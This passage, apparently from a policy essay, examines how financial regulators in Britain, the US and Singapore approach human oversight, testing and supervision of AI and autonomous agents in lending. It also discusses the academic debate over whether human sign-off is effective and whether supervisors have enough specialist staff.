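Some officials share the firms' doubts. In May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, criticised reliance on human checks of generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in Risk.net, reports their view that overseeing individual outputs is inadequate and that firms must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. This view supports making managers accountable, but it doesn't settle how much those managers should spend on tests or audits.

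The FCA expects the question of how to divide effort among the levels to become more pressing. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes a shift from AI that assists people to AI that recommends actions, starts transactions and carries out decisions within agreed parameters. When AI only recommends an action, a person can still approve it before anything happens. Once an agent carries out decisions by itself, the main human choice is what parameters to set, and that choice belongs to the design level.

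The review recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its rules. The recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider, so they impose nothing on firms. The review also reports that one in five British adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them.

Through its AI Live Testing programme, the FCA is already studying how firms test AI in real use. Each firm runs its own tests, and FCA staff examine its methods and evidence without approving the system. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, concludes from the programme that firms can't test every path an agent might take before they deploy it, and that human control, their usual fallback, is a limited way to verify what it does.

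Design review and sign-off are weaker checks on agents because firms cannot practically test every path an agent might take. This makes automatic limits and monitoring more important. For example, an agent that takes ten steps with five options at each has almost 9.8 million possible paths. At one test a second, a firm would need 113 days to try them all, and a real agent has far more options.

In the United States, the OCC's November framework for examiners suggests that banks match human involvement to factors including a system's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume, according to Morrison Foerster. Three of these also distinguish the four cases above. Volume is harder to apply, because a bank might decide that a system handling a million decisions needs more people watching it, since a fault would do more harm, or fewer, since nobody could read so many files. The evidence on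 reviewers favours a third approach, with more people testing the system and fewer approving its decisions as volume rises.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that banks classify systems by their possible consequences, how much agency the bank has given them, and the degree of human oversight. The last factor creates a loophole, because a bank could put a payment agent in a lower tier by adding an employee who approves 50 payments in ten seconds. Before accepting the lower tier, examiners would need to check whether that employee has enough time and information to refuse a payment.

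Federal examiners had begun asking about AI before the framework appeared. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. They were also asking about human oversight, vendors and kill switches. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, wants lighter supervision of low-risk uses, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). That fits the OCC's approach, provided that supervisors consider the harm a system can do to customers as well as to the bank.

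State supervisors reach some lenders that federal bank examiners do not. Their September resource covers state-licensed nonbank firms as well as state-chartered banks, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. It also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on model risk leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Twelve states have been piloting a set of AI risk questions for insurers since March. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to the August minutes of a working group at the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

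Singapore's approach gives more weight to the technology. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Firms would then choose controls in proportion to these ratings, including human oversight, testing and monitoring. The OCC, by contrast, warns against judging risk by technical sophistication. Complexity is a poor guide to how much harm a failure would do, but it does affect whether validators can find the fault in advance. It is therefore more useful for choosing the level of oversight than for deciding how much oversight to apply.

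| Position | What it is | Does it bind firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and Financial Stability Board officials, May 2026 | Public remarks | No |
| FCA's Mills Review, July 2026 | Recommendations to the FCA's board | No |
| State bank supervisors' resource, September 2026 | Material for examiners | No |
| NAIC questions on AI risk, 2026 | Pilot in 12 states | The pilot sets no new standard for AI |
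| OCC framework, November 2026 | Material for examiners | No |
| Singapore's guidelines, proposed November 2025 | Guidance | Not law, though the supervisor can consider how well a firm follows it |

The binding rules are older or narrower, and include the trading rules that require automatic limits, the duty to give refused applicants reasons and, once it applies to credit scoring, Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The newer documents mostly cover how a firm manages its AI. None of them sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for a human review.

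### The academic dispute

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. A nominal human check can also make matters worse by giving officials a reason to adopt a faulty algorithm and someone to blame when it fails.

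Green's remedy is stricter than the one most firms have in mind. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review and reject the plan. A bank that cites Green to support removing reviewers but skips these steps is following only part of the argument.

Green wrote about governments, and the public doesn't vote on a bank's credit model. The nearest equivalent is approval by a supervisor, which worked poorly for bank capital models. Green's demand for evidence applies better to lenders. A lender that wants to rely on loan officers could randomly assign some applications to them, as the American car lender did, and compare the results.

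In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Putting the Human in the Loop* (2021), Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner and Brian Tang argue that the law should hold the managers responsible for an AI system personally responsible, so that nobody can escape liability by calling the system a black box. These managers are chiefly who they mean by the "human" in the subtitle. Their proposal may seem to oppose automating a million card decisions, but it is compatible with doing so and close to what the Bank of England and Financial Stability Board officials proposed.

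The main challenge to the case against sign-off is the 2025 framework in *AI and Human Oversight*, which leaves the final decision on each loan to an officer. Its best argument is that an officer can consider circumstances missing from the data. The lending experiments give this some support, but most card applications involve no such circumstances. Where they exist, an appeal or a question on the form about recent changes, such as a new job, would reveal many of them at a much lower cost. The framework's rule is sensible for large corporate loans, where almost every file has unusual features.

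### Whether supervisors have enough staff

Supervisors' work gets harder when oversight moves to the design and audit levels. Almost any examiner can check whether a file has a signature, but judging a validation report takes someone who could have written it. Banks and technology companies also compete to hire those people. Independent Banker, a magazine for community bankers, quotes an interviewee as saying that people in supervision "are still learning" about AI.

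Suppose a supervisor has 50 specialists and oversees 400 lenders, each with 30 important models. If a full examination takes two people eight weeks and each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the team can examine about 137 models a year. Examining all 12,000 models would take about 87 years. The European Central Bank needed about five years to review capital models at 65 banks.

The supervisor therefore has to choose which models to examine, and it can use results to decide. It could have all 400 lenders score the same 500 invented applicants, and collect figures on defaults and approvals from each. If 20 lenders stood out, fully examining one model at each would occupy about seven of the 50 specialists for a year. The others could investigate complaints, test refusal notices, or examine a few models at random, so that a lender with ordinary-looking results couldn't be sure of avoiding an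 examination. Comparing lenders would miss a fault in a product they had all bought from the same vendor, so some of the random examinations should start with that product.

Outside experts can also help. The CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, has set up an advisory group on AI with members from universities, nonprofit organisations and the financial industry. Industry members may know the technology best, but they have an interest in how closely supervisors examine it.

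The Mills Review recommends that the FCA build a supervisory model that uses AI agents. Agents could read thousands of validation reports and flag those that omit a test. The FCA would have to decide how to oversee these agents. If a person had to check every flag, staff numbers would still limit how many reports the FCA could handle. Without any checks, a fault shared by the agents could lead the FCA to overlook the same weakness at hundreds of firms. The FCA could audit a random sample of the reports the agents had passed, much as a lender should audit its refusals.

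Staff and software are of limited use if examiners can't act on what they find. American regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. The request concerns cyber risks, but limits on criticism also matter for lending models. A missing validation or a weak search for fairer models may do no visible damage for years, and examiners can't supervise a model's design if they have to wait for that damage before acting.
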